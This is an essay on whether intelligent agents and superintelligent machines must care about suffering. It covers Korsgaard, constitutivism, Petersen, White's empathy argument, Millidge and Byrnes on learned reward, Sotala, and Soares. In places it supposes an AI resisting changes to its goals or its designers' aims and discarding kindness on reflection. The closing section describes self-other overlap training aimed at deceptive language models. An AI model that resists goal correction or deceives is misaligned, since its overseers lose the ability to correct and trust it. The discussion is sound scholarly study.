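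She is right that this is an unnatural way to describe the conversation, but it is a natural way to describe two lawyers settling a lawsuit, and it also fits an interrogation. "Give me the names and it will stop" is an exchange of reasons. The interrogator knows exactly why his victim wants the pain to end, and the victim knows why he wants the names, but neither adopts the other's reason. The interrogator has to hear the answers as words, because noise would be useless to him.

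Korsgaard asks why, if we grant that meanings can be shared, we shouldn't grant the same of practical reasons. We can, but she needs the stronger claim that practical reasons *must* be shared by anyone who understands them. Practical reasoning differs from reasoning about facts in this respect. Two engineers working out the height of a bridge ought to reach the same figure because there is only one height, whereas two bidders who want the same painting can understand each other's reasoning perfectly and remain opposed.

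The comparison with private language doesn't help much either. Korsgaard points out that Wittgenstein allows a personal language if someone else could in principle learn it. By the same reasoning, a personal reason is possible if someone else could in principle understand it. The torturer's reasons meet this condition.

She anticipates the objection that she has only described a fact about human psychology, that we are susceptible to one another's pressure. She notes that people respond to doorbells like obedient soldiers. She answers with Nagel's argument, in which the torturer realizes that he would resent the same treatment, that he would think the person doing it was obliged to stop, and that he would think so because he is someone. But this makes her argument depend on Nagel's at the point where it was supposed to improve on it. If a torturer can say that his own case is different because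 it is his, he can still say so after hearing the question.

Korsgaard doesn't believe that anyone fails in this way. She imagines a man who says that being tormented would be terrible for him, and then adds, "But then I am me, after all." She holds that he could mean this only if he heard the victim's words as noise. This seems too strong, because a man might hear the words, recognize another person in them, and be pleased to have that person's attention.

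In a footnote to the lecture, Korsgaard makes the more modest claim that the needs and demands of others are, strictly speaking, "incentives", which automatically come up as candidates for being reasons, as our own inclinations do. This is plausible, at least for most people. But we can reject a candidate, and a torturer who considers his victim's pain as a reason to stop and then rejects it has not failed to hear his victim.

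### Whether anyone can opt out of being an agent

Gewirth and Korsgaard both argue from what a person must accept to act at all. Philosophers call this strategy constitutivism, because it tries to derive what we ought to do from what constitutes agency. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that it leaves open why anyone should be an agent. The torturer could grant that no agent can do what he is doing without contradiction, and still ask why he should be one. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes the speech Enoch writes for such a character, who declares, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", which is something very like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency.

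The objection compares agency to a game. The rules of chess require bishops to move diagonally, but they bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and they can't supply that reason. If agency is like chess, its rules bind only those who have some reason to be agents, and that reason has to come from somewhere else. A constitutivist who appeals to some wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents faces the same problem, because Enoch can ask why anyone should take part in that activity.

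Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it is the largest activity there is, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up are all things that agents do. Second, it is closed under reflection. If I stop to ask whether chess is worth playing, I am no longer playing it, at least for the moment. But if I ask whether there is any reason to be an agent, I am still acting as one, because asking for reasons is part of agency. A person can leave agency by falling asleep or killing himself, but if he deliberates about it first, he is an agent while he deliberates. So a shmagent can't argue with us without being an agent, and unless he argues, he hasn't raised an objection.

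Paakkunainen (2018) makes the problem look smaller still by arguing, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a father has duties to his child whether or not he ever had a good reason to become a father.

In any case, the torturer is a poor candidate for a shmagent. He plans, chooses his instruments, and may answer his victim's question with an argument, so whatever binds agents as such binds him. This helps the victim only if other people's reasons bind agents as such, and Ferrero expressly leaves aside whether anyone can derive such substantial rules from agency. Ferrero also warns that closure under reflection doesn't guarantee stability under reflection. An agent has to examine agency as an agent, but he may not like what he finds. The torturer should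 therefore drop Enoch's objection and go back to disputing the argument's particular steps.

### A machine that has to work out what it wants

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, applies a related argument to machines much more intelligent than people. He cites Gibbard's Caligula as his reason for doubting that coherence alone makes an agent ethical, but he thinks coherence would be enough when combined with some beliefs that any such machine would have.

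1. Nobody can write out a complex goal in full beforehand. If a company tells a machine to maximize paperclips, do staples count? Do clips 20 nanometers long count, or clips that nobody is left alive to use?
2. So the machine has to learn what its final goal is. It does this by coherence reasoning, which means adjusting its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they fit together.
3. A coherent agent cooperates with its own future selves. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.
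4. The same connection runs backward. The machine carries on its designers' goals, and they in turn carry on other people's, so all of these goals bear on what its own goal is. *(This is the step most open to challenge.)*
5. To form one's goals by finding coherence among everyone's goals is to reason ethically.

The second step answers an old puzzle. Learning means coming closer to some standard, but any standard the machine could use to correct its final goal seems to be its real final goal. Petersen replies that coherence is too formal to be a goal itself but substantial enough to guide a choice. His example is Scrooge, who comes to value warm company more than money. We think Scrooge has both changed his basic values and improved them.

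The third step faces the same objection that Nagel faced. Henry Sidgwick, whom Petersen quotes, wrote that common sense takes the distinction between one individual and another to be "real and fundamental". If I give something up for my future self, I benefit later, which isn't so if I give it up for you. Petersen answers that the distinction looks much less deep for a mind that can be duplicated. That is a fair point, but copies are a special case. On his account, the machine and its copy belong together because they share a goal, and a torturer and his victim are about as far from sharing a goal as two agents can be. Petersen responds that a machine still working out what it wants has no settled goal to set it apart from anyone. There are just a lot of goals, and it has to find coherence among them.

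Even so, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Petersen borrows Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to protect its present goals into the future, but this gives it no reason to serve the goals of whoever came before it, and may give it a reason to resist them. If a woman discovers that her parents had her to carry on a family feud, that discovery doesn't give her a reason to hate the other family.

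Petersen can say that the machine is less like this woman than like an employee who gets a vague instruction and tries to work out what her boss meant. But the employee does this because she already wants to do what her boss meant. If the machine wants that too, someone must have given it that desire. If it doesn't, it can know what its designers intended without being moved to do it. Petersen's reply needs the same step from understanding a reason to having it that was the weak point in Korsgaard's argument.

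The difficulty is easier to see with a cruel goal such as "cause as much suffering as possible", which is at least as vague as "maximize paperclips". It doesn't specify, for example, whether boredom or the pain of insects counts. A machine with this goal would have to study its victims closely to work out what the goal requires. As it learned what they hope for and what they can't stand, its goal would become more exact. Coherence requires that the finished goal not contradict itself or assume anything false, but a precise and well-informed plan to cause suffering can meet both requirements. The machine would give up the plan only if it treated its victims' wish not to suffer as something to satisfy, and the argument was meant to establish that it would.

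Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30 percent. A machine with a simple goal that somebody could specify exactly, such as making paper clips of a certain alloy and shape, would have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says we would then be in serious trouble.

### What a successful proof would change

If someone repaired Gewirth's third step, the torturer would be committed to saying that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, while acting as though his victim had none. He would be contradicting himself about what people owe one another, but his preferences could still be formally coherent, like the spiteful landlord's.

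The three arguments are also meant to show that the torturer has a reason to stop, but a person can have a reason and act against it. Korsgaard says so when she describes the moment after the victim speaks: "Oh, you can proceed all right, but not just as you did before." She predicts that someone who hears his name called and walks on will find it difficult and will need a certain sense of rebellion. This difficulty is psychological, and how much of it a torturer feels will depend on his character and how often he has tortured before.

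People don't automatically correct the contradictions in their thinking. Gottlob Frege worked for years on a system of logic that contained one, and he kept proving theorems in it until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it in 1902. The letter shook Frege because he badly wanted the system to be consistent. To predict that the torturer would stop on seeing a proof, we would need to know that he cares about consistency as Frege did, and more than he cares about torturing the stranger.

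## The argument that understanding other minds forces care

Gewirth, Nagel and Korsgaard all try to give a torturer a reason to stop. According to a more recent argument about artificial minds, a mind good enough at predicting people would already give weight to their suffering, because a mind that didn't would be badly put together. Aaron White makes this argument unusually explicit in *Why superintelligence is necessarily empathetic*. He posted the unreviewed essay in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, under the heading "The Empathy Constraint". White, who founded an AI company, says he isn't an academic philosopher or alignment researcher by training and expects there are formal objections he hasn't considered.

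### From prediction to empathy

White starts by equating intelligence with having an accurate model of the world. He borrows from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which the best predictor finds the shortest program that would reproduce everything it has observed. An accurate model has to include people, who are harder to predict than rocks. We can predict a rock from external measurements, but a poker player acts on hopes and suspicions that nobody else can see, and she also tries to guess what the other players expect her to do.

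We couldn't use a list of everything a person has done in each situation to predict what she would do in a new one. White concludes that the best way to predict her is to simulate the process that produces her behavior, including her fears and what her experience is like. He calls this simulation "functionally identical" to empathy. He means cognitive empathy, and leaves open whether a system running the simulation would feel anything.

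Con men seem to be a counterexample, since they read people well and rob them anyway. White replies that a con man's model of his victim is only partial. The con man can predict how a lonely widow will respond when he flatters her on the telephone, but not how she will act in the many situations that don't matter to his scheme. A superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, would need to predict people in every situation, so a partial model wouldn't be enough.

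It isn't clear why a more complete model should make anyone kinder. A man who has bullied his wife for forty years may know how she would react to almost anything, and this may only help him hurt her. White therefore needs a further claim, that a system is incoherent if its world model represents suffering as an important cause of what people do but its decisions give suffering no weight. White says that such a system's "utility function contradicts its world model."

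### A planner that studies pain

Suppose a planning program's only goal is to make as many lamps as possible each month for a company. At normal speed the factory makes 10,000. At high speed it would make 12,000, but the work would injure the workers' wrists and might lead to a strike, which would reduce the month's output to zero. A crude planner that has no model of wrist injuries estimates a 5 percent chance of a strike. Expected output at high speed is then 0.95 × 12,000 = 11,400 lamps, so it speeds up the line. A better planner simulates the workers, predicts how much pain they will be in by the second week, and estimates a 40 percent chance of a strike. Expected output at high speed is then only 0.6 × 12,000 = 7,200 lamps, so it keeps the line at normal speed.

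Suppose the better planner has two more ways to run the line at high speed, each costing 100 lamps. It can buy wrist supports, which prevent the pain and bring the chance of a strike back down to 5 percent. Or it can hire migrants whom the government will deport if they strike. Their wrists will hurt just as much, but the chance of a strike falls to 1 percent.

- With wrist supports it expects 0.95 × 12,000 − 100 = 11,300 lamps.
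- With the migrants it expects 0.99 × 12,000 − 100 = 11,780 lamps.

The better planner hires the migrants. It has used everything it knows about pain but still gives pain no value as an end. White says that a system can't model suffering accurately and then ignore it without making prediction errors. That is true of the crude planner, which would have failed to foresee a strike. But the better planner's forecasts are as good as they would be if it cared about the workers. An agent can give suffering weight in its forecasts, its goals, or both, and White's argument establishes only that it must do so in its forecasts.

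If causal importance were enough to make something worth caring about, the planner would also have to care about rust, which it models closely because rust stops the machines. White considers a similar case, a model that predicts hurricanes, and answers that a hurricane isn't an agent, so there is nothing to care about. Most of us would agree, but this is a judgment about what deserves care, and the planner can't derive it from the fact that pain causes strikes.

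Sadists pose a further problem for the argument. Suppose the migrants would suffer 1,000 units of pain a month, and a planner scores each option as lamps minus *k* times pain. The indifferent planner above has *k* = 0. A kind planner with *k* = 1 scores hiring the migrants at 11,780 − 1,000 = 10,780 and buys the wrist supports instead. A sadistic planner with *k* = −1 scores it at 11,780 + 1,000 = 12,780 and hires them more eagerly than the indifferent planner did.

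The sadistic planner gives suffering exactly as much weight as the kind one does, but with the opposite sign. White calls systems incoherent if they give suffering no weight, so his charge doesn't apply to this planner. He also says that a system should weight suffering "appropriately", but this excludes the sadist only if the appropriate weight counts against suffering, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Even if the argument worked, it would show that the factory owner who never thinks about the village downstream is incoherent, but not that Caligula is.

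### Regulators and pheasants

White admits a gap between modeling suffering and caring about it. He says a chess grandmaster can model an opponent's strategy perfectly without trying to help the opponent win. A traditional chess program is an even clearer example. It works out the opponent's best reply to each possible move, then picks the move for which that reply does the opponent the least good.

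White thinks three pressures would nevertheless push a superintelligence across this gap. One is that keeping what a system values separate from what it models takes effort, so an efficient system would eventually let them merge. In support, he cites a theorem about machines and brains that control things, which Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*.

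In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state *s*, a regulator takes some action *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators chooses its action as a function of the system's state, *r* = *h*(*s*), and this is all they mean by calling the regulator a "model" of the system.

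To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. It could shift toward the action whose outcome is already more common overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator can't have been one of the best. A best regulator must therefore get the same outcome every time it meets a given state. If several actions would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

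In Conant and Ashby's example of regulation, a hunter firing at a pheasant has to adjust to changes in the bird's angle and the wind. The entropy of the outcome is 1 bit if he hits half the time, about 0.47 bits if he hits nine times out of ten, and zero if he always hits or always misses. Because entropy doesn't distinguish always hitting from always missing, someone has to specify which outcome is good, and Conant and Ashby choose hitting the bird. Nothing in the theorem implies that a hunter who models the pheasant better would start to care about the bird.

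*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a later forum essay, points out that a regulator which merely copied the system's state would count as a "model" in this sense. The essay proves a result closer to the claim in the original title. Suppose an agent must store a summary of the information it receives and learns only later which of many tasks it faces. If the agent has reason to keep the summary small and the possible tasks are varied enough, the best summary contains exactly what the agent should believe about the system given the evidence.

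This result supports White's early steps, because an agent that might have to deal with people in many ways needs a rich model of them. But it doesn't support his conclusion. The summary is useful because it serves any task that arises, so an agent could use the same model of a man to comfort him or to drive him to despair.

### Goals that depend on changing concepts

White also argues that goals have to survive changes in an agent's concepts. A superintelligence that kept improving itself might come to see "paperclip" as an arbitrary human label, and it would then need to revise its goal of making paperclips. He thinks the goals most likely to last are those that refer to the deepest features of the world, including the fact that agents have experiences that drive their behavior.

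The worry about concepts is serious. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, mentions an agent whose goal is to maximize phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. When this agent learns that there is no phlogiston, it can't pursue its goal as before. It might decide that it wanted fires all along, or heat, or nothing at all, and its old goal doesn't determine which. Most human goals survive such discoveries better, as when people who learn that a chair is mostly empty space still want to sit down.

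In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but not toward one destination. This position lies between the strong orthogonality thesis and what Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, which holds that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects diagonality because standard theories of ideal rationality leave an agent's utility function open. Taylor also rejects strong orthogonality, because a utility function has to refer to things the agent believes exist, and more intelligent agents change their minds about what exists. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to carry old values over into new concepts without distorting them.

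Taylor adds that it can be hard to separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose a prison guard thinks a blow has a one in five chance of breaking an inmate's arm, and counts a broken arm as a loss of 10. Another guard puts the chance at one in three but counts a broken arm as a loss of only 5. If a harmless blow is worth 2 to each of them, both hold back, because the expected value of striking is −0.4 for the first and about −0.33 for the second. If it is worth 3, both strike. They will agree whatever value they both place on a harmless blow, so we can't tell from this choice whether a guard thinks injuries are unlikely or doesn't much mind them.

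This matters for identifying knowing cruelty in practice, but it does less to undermine the idea that such cruelty is possible. If we suppose that a guard's beliefs about an inmate are accurate, we can't explain his behavior by attributing false ones to him.

A sadist might have to revise his goal as well. Some people with brain damage report that they feel pain but don't mind it. A sadist who learned about them would have to decide whether he had wanted his victims to feel pain or to mind it. But a nurse who wanted to relieve pain would face the same choice, so having to make it doesn't favor her goal over his. White's claim that experience is one of the deepest features of the world doesn't favor her goal either. If that claim is true, it protects goals about minds, including Caligula's, so better concepts might undermine the goal of making paperclips but not the goal of being cruel.

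Taylor says that reflection can also change values because people who think hard about what they value tend to notice symmetries and adjust their values to fit them. Geraschenko points out that understanding seems to rule out circular preferences, and suspects that an agent that understood symmetry would face further restrictions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this still leaves every goal that isn't circular, including making paperclips. Geraschenko thought there might well be theorems that rule out more. Symmetry could trouble a man who hates only his brother and can't say what is special about him, but he could restore it either by forgiving his brother or by hating everyone. Symmetry would give Caligula no reason to change, since he already treats people alike.

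Taylor says that obliqueness doesn't imply that superintelligent machines would be morally good. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, while one reader guessed 60 degrees. Taylor admits it is unclear what such a number would mean. Even a strong link between intelligence and values wouldn't establish which values intelligence leads to.

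### What cruelty costs

White's other two pressures concern the disadvantages of treating people badly. A superintelligence can't be certain that it will never meet a more powerful agent, so it has a reason to cooperate, and to build a reputation for cooperating even with the weak. An agent that genuinely cares about others can also make alliances that a purely selfish one can't.

Victims also create problems for the agent harming them, because they sabotage things and band together. White cites Karl Friston's free energy principle, under which predictive systems act to reduce the gap between their predictions and what happens. If that principle is right, a superintelligence would have a reason not to fill the world with desperate people, who are hard to predict.

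People can cooperate with their equals and still be cruel to everyone else. Early eighteenth-century pirates drew up articles that divided the plunder among the crew and compensated shipmates who lost a limb. They also tortured captives to find out where the money was.

White's claims about resistance are also in tension. He says that suffering people behave unpredictably, but also that suffering reduces them to "reactive survival machines", which ought to make them easier to predict. If it does, a ruler who wants predictable subjects might prefer them to starve rather than flourish.

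The lamp planner already has reasons of this kind. It treated its workers well while that was the best way to avoid a strike, and stopped as soon as it found a better one. White grants that each pressure could fail, but thinks that together they are compelling because they all push toward care. But they mostly support treating people well when doing so serves the agent's own goals, which is not the same as caring about them.

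By the end of the essay, White has weakened his claim. He says "attractor", meaning a state toward which minds tend to move as they become more intelligent, describes his argument better than "constraint", which suggests that nobody could build a superintelligence without empathy. He also says that because no structural pressure pushes the other way, the burden of proof falls on those who think a superintelligence could be uncaring.

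Some pressures, however, work against care. The kind lamp planner makes 480 fewer lamps a month because it buys wrist supports, so a less scrupulous competitor could undersell it. An agent that sees its goal is about to change also usually has a reason to prevent the change, as in Arbital's example of Gandhi and the pill.

We also have reason to expect intelligence to improve an agent's beliefs without improving its goals. If the planner wrongly believes that the workers' wrists don't hurt, a strike will surprise it, and it will keep losing lamps until it corrects the belief. Learning from that mistake may even make it better at predicting absenteeism or theft, because good reasoning carries over from one subject to another. But if the planner knows that their wrists hurt and doesn't care, nothing surprises it, so it has no similar way of discovering that it values lamps too much.

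Trainers can penalize bad goals, at least when they notice the results, just as agents who act on false beliefs suffer the consequences. Parents do something similar when they scold a child for pulling the cat's tail. But this correction comes from people who already care about the cat, and the child may only learn not to do it in front of them.

Even a weak attractor would matter for forecasting what machines will want. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from the orthogonality thesis to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and goals. White's pressures bear on that further claim. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) also argues for a relationship, at least in language models. He thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing. If he is right, their values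 come from text that includes a great deal about how to be cruel as well as how to be kind.

### Knowing pain as the sufferer does

The lamp planner is a good reply to White because it can predict everything the workers will do. It works less well against David Pearce ("davidpearce" on LessWrong), a philosopher who hopes technology will abolish suffering and whom White names as a forerunner. Pearce doesn't think predicting a mind is enough to understand it. Someone could know exactly how a bat's sonar works without knowing what it is like to be the bat. Pearce grants that a psychopath can often predict people better than they can predict themselves, and can know that they suffer. But in his view, the psychopath doesn't know what that suffering is like for them.

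On this view, being disturbing is part of what agony is. A mind that represented someone's agony with complete accuracy would have to represent this too, so it couldn't be indifferent. Pearce applies the point to sadists. He argues that a man who finds another person's panic at all enjoyable has misrepresented it, because panic isn't enjoyable and his own pleasure has distorted how he represents it. Pearce compares him to a patient whose brain a surgeon stimulates so that everything seems funny, even the patient's own child drowning.

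A sadist needn't make this mistake. He can recognize that the panic is horrible for his victim and be pleased *because* it is horrible. If he thought his victim was enjoying it, he would probably be disappointed. Similarly, a football fan who gloats over the other side's misery knows that they are miserable.

Pearce could answer that this man still knows only *that* the panic is horrible, and would stop if he felt it himself. Pearce points to mirror-touch synesthetes, people who feel a touch on their own skin when they watch someone touch another person. If a psychopath had a general version of this ability, he couldn't wantonly hurt anyone, because "it would be like harming himself". Pearce thinks such people couldn't run death camps.

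Suppose a surgeon connects Caligula to his prisoners so that he feels all their pain. When a prisoner suffers an amount *p*, Caligula counts his own pain as a loss of *p* and the prisoner's as a gain of *wp*, for a total of (*w* − 1)*p*. If *w* is 0.5, torture is now a net loss for him, and he stops. If *w* is 3, it is still a net gain, and he continues despite the pain. Very severe pain would probably stop him whatever his preferences were, because he would be unable to carry on, but a sufficiently bad toothache would also do that without refuting his values.

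A less committed sadist would ask the surgeon to remove the connection. Pearce could fairly say that this man can stay cruel only by choosing not to know something, and this is the best case for Pearce's view. But the man might clearly remember what the pain was like. Older students who haze new ones have often been hazed themselves. Pearce could reply that a memory of pain is only a faint copy. But then the knowledge that is supposed to stop cruelty lasts only as long as the pain, and it becomes hard to distinguish knowing the pain from being in it.

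Pearce has a further argument that doesn't depend on the sadist being in pain. He thinks each of us lives under the illusion of being at the center of the world, and that an ideally rational agent would see through it. In his example, a woman called Jane may keep drinking tonight because her desire to drink is more vivid than the stronger preference she will have tomorrow not to have a hangover. She may also eat a burger although the cow had a stronger preference not to die. Pearce thinks she makes the same mistake both times, and that a rational agent would satisfy the stronger preference. This is close to Nagel's argument, and an egoist will again reply that the cases differ because Jane will suffer the hangover herself but not the cow's death.

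Pearce could still say that a sadist who is unmoved by his victim's pain doesn't truly understand it, much as a moral realist could say that an unmoved Caligula hasn't really judged cruelty to be wrong. But Arbital notes that an agent that fails to "understand" in this sense need not be any worse at prediction. Since the sadist can predict his victims as well as anyone, his lack of understanding won't make his plans fail, and he may never notice it.

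Pearce seems to accept that telling the sadist wouldn't help. When a commenter raised the possibility of enjoying other creatures' pain, Pearce replied that he doubted he could change the commenter's mind without rewiring his brain. Such rewiring would give a sadist new knowledge and a new motive at once. If he then became kind, we couldn't tell whether he had discovered a mistake in his old preference or had just acquired an aversion that outweighed it. Some researchers suspect that ordinary learning can do some of this rewiring without anyone choosing it, because a brain that has learned to dread its own pain may start to respond the same way to signs of pain in others.

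## Whether learned reward spreads from self to others

An agent usually learns to dread pain by being hurt. Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that this dread tends to spread to other people's pain. If he is right, an agent could begin entirely selfish, learn to model other people, and come to mind their suffering without anyone giving it a reason to.

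### How dread could spread

On Millidge's account, a mammal's cortex builds a world model that can represent an enormous number of situations, but the brain's basic rewards and punishments are few and simple. The animal can't try every situation to find out how it feels, so it needs a *reward model*, which uses the world model's representation of a situation to predict how good or bad it will be. The reward model learns from situations the animal has been in and generalizes to similar ones. For example, a child who has burned her hand on a stove can predict that touching a campfire would hurt too.

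Suppose this child has also fallen off her bicycle several times, and now sees her brother fall off his. Her world model represents both falls with many of the same features, such as the gravel and the bleeding knee. Her reward model has learned to associate these features with pain, so it predicts something bad even though her own knee will be fine. Millidge calls this mistake "proto-empathy". He thinks it is hard to avoid, because a mind that kept itself and others completely separate would need two copies of every concept and at least twice as much data to learn them.

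He thinks learned reward spreads from self to others only in agents that have to learn what is rewarding. Cognitive empathy isn't enough. Any powerful predictor will learn to model minds, he says, but one that already had a complete utility function could simulate your distress perfectly and feel nothing. His claim is therefore narrower than White's, which covered any sufficiently intelligent mind.

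Millidge's theory predicts that people will feel more for those who resemble them, and he cites studies in which people empathized less with species more distantly related to humans. He also cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. These results fit the theory, but they would fit equally well if evolution had given rats a special aversion to each other's distress. Millidge's main critic agrees that mammals often care about one another but disputes his explanation for it.

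### Tofu, feta and the punishment that never comes

The critic, Steven Byrnes (2024), replies in *Against empathy-by-default* with an example about food. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased when she first sees feta, but her pleasure ends once she tastes it. Similarly, Byrnes allows that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he argues that the baby's reward model corrects the mistake because the baby feels no hug.

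Byrnes argues that a good world model has to distinguish "I am eating tofu" from "Ahmed is eating tofu", because I should chew only if I am the one eating, and only then will I stop being hungry. Once the world model separates the two situations, the reward model can learn to value one and not the other. He says the same of my being comfortable and Ahmed's being comfortable.

A very small reward model with two input features can illustrate this. "Somebody is hurt" is present for every injury, and "it is me" is present only when the agent is the victim. Each feature has a weight that starts at zero, and the model predicts a reward by adding the weights of the features present. The agent receives a reward of −10 when it is injured and 0 when Ahmed is. After each injury, the model subtracts its prediction from the actual reward and adds half the difference to the weight of every feature present.

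The agent gets hurt first. The model predicted 0 and the reward was −10, so both weights fall to −5. The model now predicts −10 for the agent's next injury, which is right. It predicts −5 for an injury to Ahmed, because only the shared feature is present. At this point the agent would give up a reward of 4 to keep Ahmed from getting hurt.

Then Ahmed gets hurt, and nothing happens to the agent. The prediction was too low by 5, so the shared weight rises to −2.5. When the agent next gets hurt, the model predicts −7.5 but the reward is −10, so both weights fall by 1.25. Each repeat of these two injuries cuts the agent's aversion to Ahmed's injuries by a quarter.

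| Stage of training | Weight on "somebody is hurt" | Weight on "it is me" | Prediction for own injury | Prediction for Ahmed's injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one injury of its own | −5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| After one round of both kinds | −3.75 | −6.25 | −10 | −3.75 |
| After ten rounds | −0.28 | −9.72 | −10 | −0.28 |
| In the long run | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Without the "it is me" feature, the model has to give every injury the same weight. If the agent's injuries and Ahmed's are equally common, the best weight is −5, and every prediction is off by 5. The agent's aversion to Ahmed's injuries lasts, but only because it can't tell his pain from its own.

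If care came only from this kind of spillover, better modeling would weaken it. Millidge partly anticipates this, since he expects larger models to have wider empathy but adds that they might also draw finer distinctions. The example is also awkward for Pearce, who thinks that a sadist misrepresents his victim's pain, because here the kind agent is mistaken and becomes indifferent when it corrects the mistake.

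### What could keep the aversion in place

Adults do feel for other people, so something must stop this correction or make up for it. A commenter on Millidge's essay used chocolate to raise the problem. If seeing someone else eat chocolate makes my brain predict that I am about to taste it, the prediction fails every time, and my brain should stop making it. Millidge replied that people lose a lot of empathy with age and exposure. He suggested that where they keep it, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then generate a real reward or punishment.

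That would solve the problem, but care would no longer come from learning alone, because evolution would have had to build the check. The check could also encourage harm. If the agent's brain punishes it by 4 whenever a friend gets hurt, it will keep wanting to protect its friends. But if its brain rewards it by 4 whenever an enemy gets hurt, it will learn to look forward to enemies getting hurt, and its predictions will be just as accurate.

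Some reactions may last because they take little effort. Many people wince when they see someone take a punch in the stomach. Byrnes points out that if a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2 percent chance of coming before a blow, it is worth tensing every time, even though you need to only about once in fifty. There is therefore little pressure on the brain to unlearn the wince. He thinks the brain judges much more precisely whether a plan is good or bad, so a man might wince whenever he sees someone hit and still order another blow.

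Another commenter suggested that people in a very social environment learn to value others' well-being because it predicts their own. Suppose Ahmed does the cooking, and the agent misses a meal worth 2 each time Ahmed is injured. The shared weight will then settle at −2 instead of 0. But if the agent learns to cook, the weight will go back to 0. Byrnes makes a similar point about driving. It was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but when he was old enough he started without a second thought.

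Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, thinks that such habits can become principles. In a prosperous and peaceful society, people rarely benefit from hurting others, and most of us come to think of it as wrong as well as imprudent. Byrnes replied that using a bookmark is nearly always useful too, but nobody thinks it's immoral not to use one. He believes that people have an innate drive to follow the norms of those they admire, and that this explains why some useful habits become moral rules and others don't. His bookmark example shows that usefulness alone doesn't turn a habit into a principle, and Barnett agreed that only some habits become principles.

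### Wanting what someone else wants

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Kaj Sotala (2023) proposes that caring about someone consists of simulating them, plus a component that makes it rewarding to think of them getting what they want. This doesn't require confusing oneself with the other person. People simulate each other all the time. When two people carry a table across a room, each can usually tell without speaking which end the other will take. A friend of Sotala's collects ball-jointed dolls. He has no particular interest in dolls, but he is happy when he hears that she has a new one, because he simulates her being happy.

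Sotala suspects that a weak form of this drive operates whenever people interact, even with strangers, and he cites the pleasure of dancing as evidence. An AI that follows instructions well must also simulate what people want, so if Sotala is right, it already has most of the mechanisms needed for kindness.

Byrnes's tofu argument doesn't apply to this proposal. Sotala knows that the dolls aren't his, and understanding his friend better would make him better at pleasing her. The difficulty is the extra component. In another version of the table example, a despot and his servant carry the table, and the despot takes the nearer end, leaving the servant to walk further. Sotala says they must simulate each other even if they hate each other, so simulation evidently doesn't require care.

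The extra component resembles the weight *w* that the landlord gave to his tenant's welfare. It is simple to add, but a weight of −0.5 is as simple as one of 0.5. A commenter on Byrnes's essay described coming from behind to win a strategy game, picturing the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. The commenter doubted that picturing the opponent more accurately would have made any difference.

Sotala also notes that the drive might attach to only one person or a small group, whose values could be malevolent. An assistant who wanted only to fulfill O'Brien's preferences would help him with the interrogation.

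Sotala contrasts his hypothesis with the view of Nate Soares, an AI theorist who thinks that human niceness depends on the details of how our ancestors lived and how our brains work. Kindness helped our ancestors find allies, but a reputation for honesty could have helped in much the same way. Even a mind that partly adopts other people's goals has to settle how far to go, how long to be patient, and how to deal with cheats. A mind that settled these questions very differently from us might not be nice in any way we would recognize.

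Soares also thinks that humans probably model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so when you imagine someone else's pain, it is already in a form that can hurt you. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, and instead have many separate parts that serve the functions pain serves in us. Its model of your pain might then be unable to affect it the way its own setbacks do. Sotala grants that people rely heavily on being built alike, but replies that language models simulate people decently despite being built very differently. This is a fair reply to doubts about cognitive empathy, but Soares is mainly worried about affective empathy.

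Soares also worries about reflective stability. An AI that notices it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera could extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it could decide the kindness is a quirk and get rid of it. Soares thinks small differences in how an agent resolves such conflicts can lead to very different values. But cruelty may be no more stable. In one of his own examples, a man who greatly enjoys sneering at his opponents has a slight doubt about it and gives it up after reflection.

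### Training a model to treat others as itself

If overlap between self and other doesn't last by default, engineers could try to produce it deliberately. *Self-Other Overlap*, a forum post from the company AE Studio, introduced a training method that makes a model's internal activity when it reasons about others more similar to its activity when it reasons about itself. Neuroscience partly inspired the method. People who perform extreme acts of altruism, for example, show unusually similar activity in one brain region when they are in distress and when someone else is.

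Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried the method on three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. One prompt gave the model the goal of stealing an item and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The other gave that goal to a man called Bob and asked which room the model would suggest to him. For each pair, the researchers measured the mean squared difference between the model's activations on the two prompts at one layer, and adjusted the model to reduce it.

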